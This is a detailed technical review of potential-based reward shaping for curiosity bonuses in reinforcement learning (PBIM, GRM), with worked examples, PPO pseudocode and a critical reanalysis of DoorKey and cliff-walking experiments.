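Lidayan and colleagues tested this version in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Each step costs 1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. They trained PPO with three shaping rewards based on the car's horizontal distance from the lowest point of the valley, with ten runs for each:

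- **The distance itself.** The car moved further from the valley floor early in training, but eventually avoided the goal to collect more bonus. The bonus was four times the distance, so it exceeded the cost of a step whenever the distance was above 0.25.
- **The distance as an ordinary state potential.** The optimal policy stayed the same, but learning did not improve. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the negative rewards for rolling back, which the car needs to do to gain speed, may be the reason.
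- **The greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time.** The car explored further sooner and learned to reach the goal faster, without avoiding it later.

The greatest distance the car has reached is bounded by the width of the track and never falls, even when the car rolls back, so it meets the theorem's conditions. The comparison favours a potential that represents progress in learning over one that represents the car's position. However, it covers only one small task, and the designers knew that distance mattered there.

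Prediction error can rise and fall, so it doesn't meet the conditions. Lidayan and colleagues therefore replaced the ICM reward with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model at the current state, which marks unfamiliar places. The other is the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. The fixed model and the set stay the same during an episode but can change between batches of episodes.

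They tested the replacement in a chain of eight states with a reward at the far end. An action called "watch TV" moved the agent at random between two states near the start. With the original prediction-error bonus and a curiosity coefficient of η = 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch the television. At η = 4, the random moves bring an average bonus of 1 per step, because the model is wrong by one state half the time. With the two potentials, the agent found the reward sooner than it did without any bonus, and it kept collecting the reward. Each potential also helped on its own. Designing the potentials took more work than applying PBIM, which would have used the original prediction errors.

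Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM's correction at the end of each episode. They argue that a potential measuring the value of information should not vanish when an episode ends, because what the agent has learned remains useful in later episodes. This is a good reason to keep the potential when the aim is to maximize reward over a whole lifetime of learning. PBIM has the narrower aim of leaving unchanged the policies that are best within each episode, where information that becomes useful only later has no value. Its correction cancels only the intrinsic reward, so the predictor and the visit counts still carry over to the next episode.

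### Learned progress as a potential

A learned potential can also represent progress towards a goal. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 3,400 hours of video to estimate from camera images how much of a manipulation task a robot has completed. This estimate, between 0 and 1, serves as the potential. They call the model a General Reward Model (GRM). It is unrelated to Generalized Reward Matching, which is also abbreviated GRM.

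Tan and colleagues show why the discount factor must appear in the difference. If the agent receives Φ(s') − Φ(s), the discounted total over an endless task is

−Φ(s(0)) + (1−γ)[Φ(s(1)) + γΦ(s(2)) + γ²Φ(s(3)) + …]

The second term rewards the agent for every step it spends in a state with high estimated progress. A robot that has nearly inserted a part can collect this reward by holding still, while trying again might knock the part out of place. With γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the second term disappears and only −Φ(s(0)) remains. In an ablation on three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this form of shaping and 41.3% without it. Tan and colleagues report that the robots without it reached good-enough states and then stagnated.

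The estimate depends partly on the progress estimated at the previous step, so it isn't strictly a function of the current state. Forbes and colleagues' theorem allows this, as long as each estimate keeps the value it had when the agent reached the state. The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* sums over an endless task, so in episodes with a time limit the program would need Grześ's rule as well.

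## What the learning algorithm must do for the guarantee to hold

PBIM's theorem is about the values of actions given the episode's full history so far, but most training algorithms estimate values from the current observation alone. They also rescale, truncate and reuse rewards in ways that the theorem doesn't cover. An agent can therefore learn to pursue the bonus even if the program applies every bonus and correction exactly as the rule requires.

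### Two routes into one room

Suppose an episode has three steps and γ = 1. At step 0 the agent goes left, for an intrinsic reward of 1, or right, for an extrinsic reward of 0.5. Each action leads to a different room, and from either one the agent moves into a shared room at step 1. At step 2 it leaves the shared room and the episode ends. The only other reward is PBIM's correction at step 2, which is −1 if the agent went left and 0 if it went right. The full returns are 0 for left and 0.5 for right, so right is the better choice, as it would be without the intrinsic reward.

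Suppose the agent uses one-step Q-learning with a table that identifies each state only by its room. The shared room has a single entry, although the reward there is −1 after the left route and 0 after the other. If a fraction p of the visits came by the left route, the entry settles around the average, −p. Q-learning passes this value back to both earlier rooms, and from them to the first choice.

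| How the agent learns | Value of left | Value of right | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns with PBIM | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| One-step Q-learning with PBIM | 1 − p | 0.5 − p | Left |
| One-step Q-learning with the plain bonus | 1 | 0.5 | Left |
| One-step Q-learning with GRM, D = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |

With PBIM, this agent prefers left for every p, by the same margin as with the plain bonus, because the correction lowers both values equally and so no longer offsets the bonus. More training doesn't help. If the agent goes left almost every time, p approaches 1 and the value of left approaches its correct value of 0, but the value of right falls to −0.5.

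GRM with a delay of one step avoids the error here because it subtracts the 1 at step 1, when the agent is still in the room that only the left route reaches. But if both actions led straight into the shared room, GRM would subtract the 1 there, and the agent would again prefer left. In general, whatever the learner uses as its state must determine the outstanding balance B(t), the intrinsic reward that the program has not yet cancelled.

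Whether the learner needs memory depends on the novelty signal as well as the delay. With RND and a delay of D = 1, the balance depends only on the current observation as long as the predictor's weights stay fixed, so even a learner without memory can represent it. With ICM, an episodic count or a longer delay, the learner needs some memory of the episode.

Forbes and colleagues used a tabular Q-learning agent with RND in their cliff-walking tests, and both versions with D = 1 consistently reached the optimal policy. This result fits the argument above, but the tests don't isolate the cause, because a longer delay also makes the corrections larger.

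### Giving the critic a memory

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the history of states the agent has visited, and argues that the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma adds in an August 2026 preprint that the guarantee must refer to histories, not states, if the potential depends on the full history and no shorter summary is sufficient.

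For PBIM, the running total A(t) is a sufficient summary, because the remaining discounted shaping rewards add up to −A(t). The program already keeps A(t) for the correction, so it can also give the critic A(t) as an input. In the example, the shared room would then have separate entries for A = 1 and A = 0, and one-step learning would find the right values. The policy doesn't need this input, because A(t) lowers the value of every action equally.

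A recurrent network can learn such a summary. In their DoorKey experiments, Forbes and colleagues gave the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from one step to the next. They added it because the agent sees only part of the grid, but it could also help the critic track the balance. Tracking the balance is harder than remembering whether the agent holds the key, because the critic has to estimate a weighted sum of bonuses over up to 640 steps.

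Longer returns reduce the problem in a different way. PPO usually combines returns of several lengths, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. At λ = 0 the algorithm uses one real reward and then the critic's estimate, and at λ = 1 it uses all the rewards up to the end. Suppose the two routes in the example merge into a series of k shared rooms, with the correction in the last one, and the critic has learned the average value of each room. The estimated advantage of left over right is then

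0.5 − λ^k

The true difference is −0.5, so the estimate is exact only at λ = 1. The agent prefers the right action as long as λ^k is greater than 0.5. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, this holds for up to 13 shared rooms. With 100 shared rooms, λ^k is about 0.006, and the agent again compares the actions almost as if there were no correction.

### Why a fully informed critic removes the benefit

These remedies also weaken the bonus. With full returns, PBIM changes the return from step t by −A(t), which is fixed before the agent chooses its action. A policy-gradient method makes actions more or less likely according to the returns that follow them, so adding the same amount for every action has no effect on the expected update.

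*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves the corresponding result for ordinary potential-based shaping and adds that shaping can increase the variance of the updates. If an agent learns from full returns and hasn't yet found a task reward, PBIM therefore only adds noise to its updates and doesn't systematically encourage it to explore.

A critic that represents −A(t) exactly removes the noise, but it also removes the bonus's influence on learning. A critic without memory may never learn to represent −A(t) exactly, while one that receives A(t) as an input may do so before the agent finds the goal.

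Other papers on shaping distinguish the optimal policy from what an agent learns in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that choices such as the function approximator and exploration method can keep an agent from reaching the true optimum in reasonable time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the agent's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards determine how well shaping can guide exploration.

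*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which derives potentials from a language model, argues that the guarantee carries over to critics that learn from their own estimates, provided the critic receives the shaped reward consistently. This condition is reasonable when the critic can work out the potential from its input. It is not enough for PBIM, because the Q-learning agent in the three-step example received every shaped reward and still chose wrongly.

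Bahrpeyma's review similarly concludes that the invariance theorems in general cover the shaped task but not function approximation, critics that learn from their own estimates, or replayed data. Bahrpeyma accepts PBIM's structural guarantee but does not independently confirm that it is robust in deep reinforcement learning.

### How large the last correction becomes

Even a critic with a perfect memory has to cope with the size of the correction. If every intrinsic reward equals c, the amount that PBIM subtracts on the last step is

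c/γ + c/γ² + … + c/γ^(N−1) = c(γ^−(N−1) − 1)/(1−γ)

This grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the power γ^−(N−1) doubles about every 69 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Episode length N | Last correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | about 64c |
| 0.99 | 640 | about 61,000c |
| 0.99 | 4,500 | about 4 × 10²¹c |
| 0.995 | 640 | about 4,700c |
| 0.999 | 4,500 | about 89,000c |
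| 1 | 4,500 | 4,499c |

The table's first two episode lengths are the limits in cliff walking and DoorKey. The third is the limit that Forbes and colleagues used in 2025 in Montezuma's Revenge, where PBIM's learning collapsed. They estimated the last reward at around 10¹⁹ and observed rewards of that size. Their estimate divides a single reward of about 1 by 0.99^4500. The table's total is about 100 times larger because it assumes a bonus on every step.

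The critic has trouble well before the balance becomes extremely large. With a constant bonus c per step and γ = 0.99, the balance reaches 100c after 69 steps. From then on, a 1% error in the critic's estimate of the balance is at least as large as the bonus for a step, and it obscures the signal that should guide exploration.

Subtracting the average bonus removes the correction entirely if every bonus is the same, but otherwise the differences from the average still grow just as fast. At γ = 0.99, if the first bonus of a 640-step episode exceeds the average by 0.1, that difference alone adds about 62 to the last correction.

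Large corrections also cause rounding errors. Near 4 × 10²¹, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 500,000 apart, so adding a task reward of 1 to a correction of that size doesn't change the stored value. Storing the two rewards separately avoids this.

### Matching the discount factor to the critic

The correction must use the discount factor of the critic that receives it. If the correction uses γ_c and the critic uses γ, a bonus F with a correction k steps later changes the return by

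F × (1 − (γ/γ_c)^k)

The bonus and its correction cancel only if the critic's discount factor, γ, equals the one used to compute the correction, γ_c. If γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.995, the agent keeps about 40% of a bonus received 100 steps before the end of the episode. Using a plain sum of the earlier bonuses as the correction is equivalent to setting γ_c = 1, and the agent keeps 63%. If γ = 0.995 and γ_c = 0.99, the correction removes the whole bonus and about 65% more, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid novelty.

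Many agents have two critics, one for the extrinsic return and one for the intrinsic return, and add their results when updating the policy. Burda and colleagues set up RND this way, with a discount factor of 0.999 for extrinsic rewards and 0.99 for intrinsic rewards. In this setup, PBIM uses the intrinsic factor, 0.99. Every action at step t still has the same intrinsic return, −A(t), so the best actions are those with the highest extrinsic return, discounted by the extrinsic factor.

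With two critics, the designer can also raise the intrinsic factor without changing the task's objective. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the last correction in a 4,500-step episode from about 10²¹ bonuses to fewer than 100,000 (see table). A factor of 1 is also possible, because episodes are finite and the bonuses cancel. Forbes and colleagues kept 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge, so their results don't show how PBIM would perform there with a higher factor.

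RND also treats the intrinsic return as non-episodic, continuing the sum into the next episode so that dying does not cut off future novelty. In theory this makes no difference to PBIM, because the shaping rewards of each later episode total zero. In practice, the intrinsic critic may wrongly estimate the value of the next episode's start as, say, 5, so that ending the current episode seems to bring a reward of 5γ. For PBIM it is safer to set the intrinsic value after the last step to zero, which is its exact value.

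### Time limits and unfinished rollouts

PBIM must apply the correction both at termination, when the agent reaches a goal or dies, and at truncation, when time runs out. Environments often distinguish between the two, and a program might apply the correction only at termination. In DoorKey with γ = 0.99 and a constant bonus of 0.005, an agent that reaches the goal at step 300 would then receive 1 for the goal and a correction of about −9.7, while an agent that wanders until the time limit would keep all its bonuses. This gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid the goal than the plain bonus would.

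When a time limit truncates an episode, some programs add the critic's estimate for the last state to the return, because the task would have continued without the limit. With two critics, a program can do this for the extrinsic return and still apply the intrinsic correction. PBIM does not require a fixed episode length, although Bahrpeyma's summary table lists it as a requirement.

PPO introduces another kind of cut. It usually collects a fixed number of steps, called a rollout, from each copy of the environment and then updates the networks, whether or not the episodes have finished. The program must carry A over to the next rollout. If it resets A to zero at the boundary, the agent keeps every bonus from before the cut.

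Cutting episodes into rollouts also limits the benefit of longer returns. With rollouts of 128 steps, a 640-step episode spans five rollouts, and the correction appears only in the last. In the first four, the agent receives only bonuses, and only the critic's estimate at the boundary can account for the correction still to come. Setting λ to 1 does not change this, because the return can include real rewards only up to the end of the rollout. The program could use the exact value −A at the boundary instead of the critic's estimate, but this would remove the bonus's influence from the rollout sooner.

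### Replay buffers

Algorithms such as deep Q-learning store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Bahrpeyma separates three properties that are easy to confuse in this setting:

- **Invariance:** the potentials on successive steps match, so the shaping rewards telescope.
- **Faithful reconstruction:** each stored transition keeps the shaping reward that the agent received.
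- **A stable target:** the values that the critic is learning do not drift because the potential keeps changing.

Storing the reward as the agent received it meets the first two requirements but not the third, because the buffer mixes transitions from different stages of training, when the same room had different levels of novelty.

For PBIM, this means storing the converted reward, including the correction. If the program recomputes old bonuses with the newest RND predictor but keeps the old corrections, the two no longer cancel. It could instead recompute every bonus in an episode with one predictor and derive a new correction from them. This is consistent within the episode, but each recomputation slightly changes the task the critic learns. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer at each change, but found no controlled study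 comparing these options.

Random sampling also makes the correction rare. In episodes of 640 steps, only one transition in 640 contains it, so about two-thirds of random batches of 256 transitions contain only bonuses. The rest include a correction thousands of times larger than a bonus. Deep Q-learning usually relies on one-step or short returns, so the shared-room problem is at its worst here unless the buffer also stores A as part of the state.

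Algorithms that train only on fresh data, such as PPO, avoid the mismatch between old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma points out that their critics still have to track a changing reward.

### Scale first, convert second

Multiplying all the shaping rewards by the same constant does no harm, because it scales the bonuses and their corrections equally. A multiplier that changes during an episode can stop them from cancelling. For example, suppose γ = 1 and the program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. If a bonus of 1 arrives when the estimate is 1, and its correction of −1 arrives when the estimate is 2, the agent receives 1 and loses only 0.5.

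The program should therefore scale the bonus before converting it. If the program estimated the spread from converted rewards, a single correction of −61,000c would also inflate the estimate, and dividing by it would reduce the following bonuses to almost nothing.

If the program gradually reduces the bonus over training, it must likewise apply the changing weight before computing the shaping reward. Bahrpeyma points out that, for ordinary potentials, multiplying the shaping reward by a changing weight w does not preserve the guarantee. The weight has to be part of the potential, which gives γw(t+1)Φ(s') − w(t)Φ(s). In PBIM, the program does this by multiplying F by the weight before adding the result to A.

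Clipping does more damage because it can remove almost all of the correction at the end of an episode. Suppose a program limits each shaping reward to between −1 and 1 after conversion, and the agent receives a bonus of 0.01 on each step of a 640-step episode with γ = 0.99. The correction should be about −614, but clipping reduces it to −1. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses total 0.998 and the clipped correction subtracts only 0.0016. The agent keeps more than 99% of the bonus, so the effect is almost the same as using the plain intrinsic reward.

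Some critics are trained with a loss that limits the influence of large errors, which can have the same effect without changing any reward. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the correction in a given state is −600 on a tenth of the visits and 0 otherwise, the average is −60, but a critic trained with a Huber loss that becomes linear above an error of 1 settles at about −0.1.

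Clipping the task reward can also change the optimal policies. Burda and colleagues clipped game rewards to between −1 and 1. Forbes and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 experiments because it would erase the difference between a reward of 1,000 and one of 2,000, and that difference can determine which one the agent should collect first. They divided all game rewards by 1,000 instead, and the agent performed significantly worse without this scaling.

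### A PPO training loop

The following pseudocode combines these requirements for PPO with two critics, V_E for extrinsic rewards and V_I for intrinsic rewards. The weight beta is constant.

```
for each environment e: A[e] = 0

repeat until training ends:

    # Collect a rollout of T steps from each environment
    repeat T times, for each environment e:
        x = current observation of e
        a = action drawn from policy(x)
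        x_next, R, terminated, truncated = step(e, a)
        F = novelty(x_next) / scale        # scale first
        A_before = A[e]

        if terminated or truncated:
            F_paid = -A[e]                 # the correction
            A[e] = 0
            reset e
        else:
            F_paid = F
            A[e] = (A[e] + F_paid) / gamma_I

        store x, a, x_next, R, F_paid, A_before, A[e],
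              terminated, truncated

    # Extrinsic advantages: rewards R, discount gamma_E
    #   after termination:        next value = 0
    #   after truncation:         next value = V_E(x_next),
    #                             or 0 if the limit is part of the task
    #   at the end of a rollout:  next value = V_E(x_next)
    adv_E = advantages(R, V_E, gamma_E)

    # Intrinsic advantages: rewards F_paid, discount gamma_I
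    #   after termination or truncation:  next value = 0
    #   at the end of a rollout:          next value = V_I(x_next, A[e])
    adv_I = advantages(F_paid, V_I, gamma_I)

    update policy with PPO, using adv_E + beta * adv_I
    fit V_E(x) and V_I(x, A_before) to their returns
    train the novelty predictor and update scale
```

The intrinsic critic does not need A as an input if it has another form of memory. A can span many orders of magnitude, so a compressed version, such as its logarithm with the sign kept, may be easier for a network to use. For normalized PBIM, the program subtracts the average F̄ from F before giving it as a reward. For GRM with a delay of D, the intrinsic reward in the second branch becomes F(t) − F(t−D)/γ_I^D once D steps have passed. Nothing else needs to change, because A tracks the intrinsic reward not yet cancelled, and the last intrinsic reward cancels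 whatever is left.

One way to catch mistakes is to add up the discounted values of F_paid over each finished episode. The total should be zero, apart from rounding. If it is zero for episodes that reach the goal but not for those that run out of time, the program is probably missing the correction at truncation. Bahrpeyma recommends similar tests for loops that yield a net gain in reward and for leaks at terminal states.

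But the three-step example would pass the first check, because its rewards cancel in every episode, even though the agent still goes the wrong way. The second check is to compare V_I with −A during training. They should differ early on, or the bonus has no effect. If they still differ late in training, the agent may be pursuing a bonus that will later be subtracted.

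## Results in MiniGrid DoorKey and cliff walking

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in two small grid tasks, DoorKey and cliff walking. The best policy in both is the shortest safe route to a goal, so extra steps are a sign that the bonus has distracted the agent. Their May 2024 conference paper compares four reward schemes, and the extended October 2024 paper adds four versions of GRM. GRM with a delay of ten steps did better than PBIM in DoorKey, but each DoorKey result comes from a single training run. The cliff-walking agents had ten runs each, but the two papers report different outcomes.

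### The DoorKey experiment

In the 8 × 8 version of MiniGrid's DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in the bottom right corner. The layout and the length of the shortest route change between episodes. The agent sees at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it, and an episode stops after 640 steps.

Forbes and colleagues describe the task reward as 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. MiniGrid's documentation gives a slightly different reward for success: 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). If the experiment used this version, each wasted step would reduce the discounted task reward slightly more. For an agent beside the goal at step 36, with γ = 0.995, the loss would be about 0.006 instead of 0.005. That is still less than half of the 0.0125 bonus the agent can earn for the step when α = 0.025, so the agent would still have an incentive to stall.

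The bonus was the count reward α/n, where n was the number of visits to a state defined by the agent's position and key status. The count ignored the direction the agent faced and whether the door was open, so turning on the spot counted as another visit to the same state. The agents were trained with PPO, using a network with an LSTM layer. Sixteen copies of the environment ran in parallel for a total of 10 million steps.

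Forbes and colleagues ran each of eight reward schemes in three settings of α and γ. The schemes were no bonus, the raw bonus, and normalized and unnormalized versions of PBIM, GRM with D = 1, and GRM with D = 10. By the stalling inequality, an agent beside the goal doesn't benefit from wasting a step at α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, but it does benefit from wasting two or three steps in the other settings.

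An agent counted as converged if it never ran out of time over the last 1,000 recorded points. The final episode length is the mean over those points, and the time to convergence is when the average length first fell below that mean. Each cell below gives the time to convergence in millions of frames, then the final episode length in steps.

| Reward scheme | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
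|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 / 35.9 | never / 634.8 | never / 634.8 |
| Raw bonus | 1.46 / 37.3 | 2.88 / 60.5 | 6.07 / 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.67 / 36.4 | 1.67 / 51.8 | 1.26 / 51.2 |
| PBIM, unnormalized | 2.29 / 37.1 | never / 635.9 | never / 634.7 |
| GRM D = 10, normalized | 1.85 / 36.8 | 1.50 / 37.1 | 1.19 / 38.0 |
| GRM D = 10, unnormalized | 1.01 / 37.4 | 1.17 / 37.6 | 1.18 / 37.6 |
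| GRM D = 1, normalized | later than no bonus / 36.9 | 2.62 / 36.3 | 1.67 / 37.5 |
| GRM D = 1, unnormalized | earlier than normalized D = 1 / 36.2 | never / 634.5 | 5.86 / 35.7 |

### How much distraction remained

At γ = 0.995, the raw bonus both helped and distracted the agent. The agent without a bonus never learned the task. The agent with the raw bonus reached the goal reliably but took about 60 steps, while other agents needed about 36. Some of the extra steps may be detours rather than stalling, because at α = 0.025 the bonus for an unvisited square is five times the reward lost by delaying one step beside the goal. The papers report only episode lengths, which aren't enough to distinguish detours from stalling.

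Normalized PBIM partly reduced the distraction. At α = 0.025, the shortest average was 35.7 steps. The raw-bonus agent took 26.3 more steps than that and the PBIM agent took 15.5 more, so PBIM removed about 40% of the excess. With D = 10, the excess was about 2 steps.

In theory, all the converted rewards have the same optimal policies as the task, so the PBIM agent's 15.5 steps reflect what it failed to learn in 10 million frames. The late correction may have kept the agent pursuing the bonus for too long, as Forbes and colleagues suggest, or the critic may have failed to account for the bonuses still awaiting correction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

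At α = 0.025, PBIM also learned nearly five times as fast as the raw bonus. It reached a lower final level sooner, so the definition of convergence can't explain its lead. But at α = 0.02 it was only 1.7 times as fast, and in the easiest setting the raw bonus was faster, at 1.46 million frames against 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the PBIM agent learned to ignore the bonus too early. All eight agents ended within 1.5 steps of each other in that setting, so PBIM had hardly any distraction to prevent.

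Convergence times are harder to compare when the final levels differ, because each agent's time depends on its own final mean. At α = 0.025, unnormalized GRM with D = 1 took 5.86 million frames to converge, longer than PBIM, but it converged to 35.7 steps, a level PBIM did not reach. Forbes and colleagues point out a similar problem in the easiest setting. Normalized GRM with D = 10 learned to reach the goal consistently before the raw-bonus agent did, but it has a later convergence time because it took longer to settle. They kept this definition of convergence because they had chosen it before running the experiments. Measuring when each agent first averaged below a fixed threshold, such as 65 steps, would have made the times easier to compare.

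### Normalization and the choice of delay

Without normalization, PBIM at γ = 0.995 failed as completely as training with no bonus. A rough calculation shows that the correction on the final step can outweigh the goal reward. Suppose that, at α = 0.025, an untrained agent stumbles on the goal at step 300 after visiting 20 squares 15 times each. Its average bonus is about 0.0055. On the step where the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, the correction would be about −3.8 if the bonuses were spread evenly over the episode, and larger in magnitude if most came early. Until the critic learns to connect that loss with the earlier bonuses, reaching the goal appears to be worse than not reaching it.

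This fits the explanation by Forbes and colleagues that unnormalized PBIM makes late states look bad. It also fits the results for D = 10, where normalization made little difference because at most ten bonuses remain uncorrected at any time.

The experiment did not include an agent that received the raw bonus minus its average, without the potential-based correction. Subtracting the average makes a typical extra step earn roughly no bonus, which could by itself remove much of the incentive to stall. Subtracting a constant can also give the agent an incentive to finish quickly, which would help in DoorKey because reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode early. Some of normalized PBIM's advantage over the raw bonus may therefore come from the subtraction rather than the correction.

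The results for D = 1 are erratic. The unnormalized version never converged at α = 0.02 but achieved the shortest episodes of all at α = 0.025. Forbes and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger bonus, but a 25% increase in α is small for such a large effect. Chance variation in a single run could also explain it.

GRM with D = 10 has the most convincing results here. Both versions converged in all three settings, after 1.01 to 1.85 million frames, and ended between 36.8 and 38.0 steps. But the experiment included only three delays (1 step, 10 steps and the whole episode), so it does not show that 10 is the best delay even for DoorKey. A longer task might need a different delay.

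### One run for each result

Forbes and Roberts describe the shaded bands in their DoorKey plots as the spread among "16 trials", but the longer conference paper describes the same bands as the spread among 16 processes. In PPO, parallel processes collect experience for one shared network, so poor initial weights or an early failure to find the goal would affect all 16. The 16 processes therefore count as one trial of the learning method.

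Neither 2024 paper on DoorKey mentions repeating runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The extension's figures for the four original schemes are identical to the conference paper's, so it adds runs for GRM but does not rerun the earlier experiment. The failure of the agent with no bonus at γ = 0.995 probably also comes from a single run. The table lists it twice, but α has no effect without a bonus.

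Forbes and colleagues compared episode lengths with one-sided t-tests on points from the end of each run. For PBIM against the raw bonus, they report t-values of 36.5 at α = 0.025 and 27.4 at α = 0.02. For the first value, they seem to have treated a very large number of episodes as independent. With the reported spreads of 22.7 and 27.9 steps, a difference of 10.8 steps gives a t-value of 36.5 only if each mean comes from nearly 15,000 independent episodes.

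Testing this many episodes can show that one trained network takes fewer steps than another, but not that the method would produce a better network if training were repeated. If final episode lengths had a standard deviation of 8 steps between seeds, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 10.8 steps about a third of the time, and nearly all of those differences would be highly significant under the t-test.

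This kind of variation is common in small grid tasks. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach various goals on an open 8 × 8 grid, using 20 seeds. Success rates ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, with the same environment, network, learning rule and distribution of goals.

The α = 0.02 and α = 0.025 settings in the DoorKey table are similar enough to serve as an informal check on luck. The final lengths barely change between them: 60.5 and 62.0 for the raw bonus, 51.8 and 51.2 for normalized PBIM, and 37.1 and 38.0 for normalized GRM with D = 10. Chance alone is therefore less likely to have produced their order. The convergence times are less stable, with the raw bonus's more than doubling from 2.88 to 6.07 million frames, so the fivefold speed-up could easily change with another seed.

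The reported statistics for the easiest setting also contain a mistake. The papers call the difference between unnormalized PBIM and the raw bonus not significant, giving t = 1.8 and p = 0.32. In a sample this large, a one-sided test with t = 1.8 gives a p-value of about 0.036. The printed value may be a misprint for 0.032, which would make the difference significant at the usual 0.05 level. The difference is only 0.2 steps, so the mistake doesn't affect any important conclusion.

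*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests rewards written by a language model on tasks that include DoorKey 8 × 8. Its main comparisons use Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, and a correction for multiple comparisons. The extended PBIM paper mentions no such correction for its eight schemes and three settings. The 2026 paper also compared shaped agents with unshaped agents given extra training on DoorKey and the related task KeyCorridor. Shaping raised the final success rate by 92.9 percentage points on one task and 73.8 on the other. The unshaped agents therefore succeeded in at most about a quarter of episodes on either task, which makes the failure of the agent with no bonus at γ = 0.995 more believable.

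### Cliff walking

In cliff walking, the agent starts at the bottom left of a wide grid and must reach the bottom right. The tiles between them are a cliff. Falling off gives a reward of -100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other step gives -1. Moves always succeed, so the best route goes up one row, along the cliff edge and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps and has a return of 88.

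Forbes and colleagues used tabular Q-learning here, with γ = 0.99 and an RND bonus multiplied by 1,000. Q-learning solves this task easily without any bonus, so the experiment tests whether PBIM can neutralize an unhelpful one. They gave the RND predictor a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁶, because a faster predictor would soon have made almost no errors and the bonus would have vanished.

The agents chose a random action with probability ε, which started at 1 and fell to 0.1. On the short grid, the two papers lowered ε on different schedules and got different results. Both papers ran each agent ten times.

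| | Conference paper | Extended paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Fall in ε per episode | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| Episodes until ε reaches 0.1 | 2,250 | 180 |
| No curiosity | Reaches the goal | Finds the best route after about 500 episodes |
| Raw RND bonus | Never reaches the goal | Catches up at about 4,000 episodes |
| PBIM, unnormalized | Never reaches the goal | Learns slowly, but faster than raw RND |
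| PBIM, normalized | Matches the agent without curiosity | Learns about as fast as the agent without curiosity |

In both papers the raw bonus distracts the agent, and normalized PBIM largely prevents this. The distraction stops the agent from ever reaching the goal in the conference paper, but only delays learning in the extended paper. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since the raw RND agent caught up at about the point where the earlier experiment ended. The agents in the extended paper also stopped acting mostly at random much sooner. Forbes and colleagues do not say which change was responsible.

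In cliff walking, returns during training are a poor measure of the final policy. With ε = 0.1 and four equally likely random actions, an agent on the shortest route has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of 11 steps, so about a quarter of its training episodes end in the cliff. An agent that walks one row higher takes longer but falls less often, so it can have a better average return during training.

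The extended paper therefore also tested the final policies without random actions. Only the agent without curiosity and both versions of GRM with D = 1 consistently achieved the best return of 88. Normalized PBIM did not, although a map of the action its ten runs chose most often in each square shows the best route. Such a map can show the best route even if some of the runs don't follow it. Unnormalized GRM with D = 10, the delay that worked best in DoorKey, produced the worst final policies.

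The best delay differs between the two experiments. Memory is one possible reason, since the DoorKey agents had an LSTM, while the Q-learning table had no memory of the route. But the experiments also differ in their bonus, algorithm and need for exploration.

Normalization helped in cliff walking, but possibly only because it removed most of the bonus. A predictor that learns very slowly gives each tile nearly the same bonus throughout training. If the bonuses also differ little between tiles, subtracting their average leaves little to distract the agent. The papers do not report how large the bonus was after normalization.

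### The longer cliff

To test whether PBIM also speeds up learning, Forbes and colleagues widened the grid to 50 columns, where random actions rarely reach the goal. For this grid, both papers report ten runs per agent, each with 10,000 episodes of at most 100 steps and ε falling by 0.0005 per episode.

In the conference paper, normalized PBIM had a significantly higher training return than the agent without curiosity, but raw RND did not. None of the three agents learned a stable route. Their average returns stayed below −100, which means most episodes ended in the cliff. The RND agents never got past column 42. The PBIM agents had found the goal, but their value estimates for earlier squares did not yet reflect it, and their returns began to improve only near the end of training.

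In the extended paper, all eight agents learned to reach the goal, including the one without curiosity. In tests without random actions, the best agents were the one without curiosity, both versions of GRM with D = 1, and the normalized versions of PBIM and GRM with D = 10. Their returns averaged around 48, and the others needed at most one more step on average. PBIM no longer had an advantage over no curiosity, and the longer grid no longer created the difficulty it was meant to. The extended paper doesn't explain these changes. The printed settings are the same, so the cause may be an unreported change in the program.

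Forbes and colleagues say the best possible return on this grid is 49, in 52 steps. If steps are counted as on the short grid, where the best route takes 13, the best route here takes 51 steps (one up, 49 across and one down) and returns 50. An agent that walks one row further from the cliff takes two more steps and gets 48. The best agents may therefore have typically taken this safer route, or made some other small detour, instead of following the edge.

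The longer cliff thus gives little evidence that PBIM speeds up learning. The better evidence comes from DoorKey at γ = 0.995, where agents failed without a bonus but learned the task with any of several converted bonuses. The raw bonus was also enough to learn the task, and the main benefit of converting it was a shorter final route.

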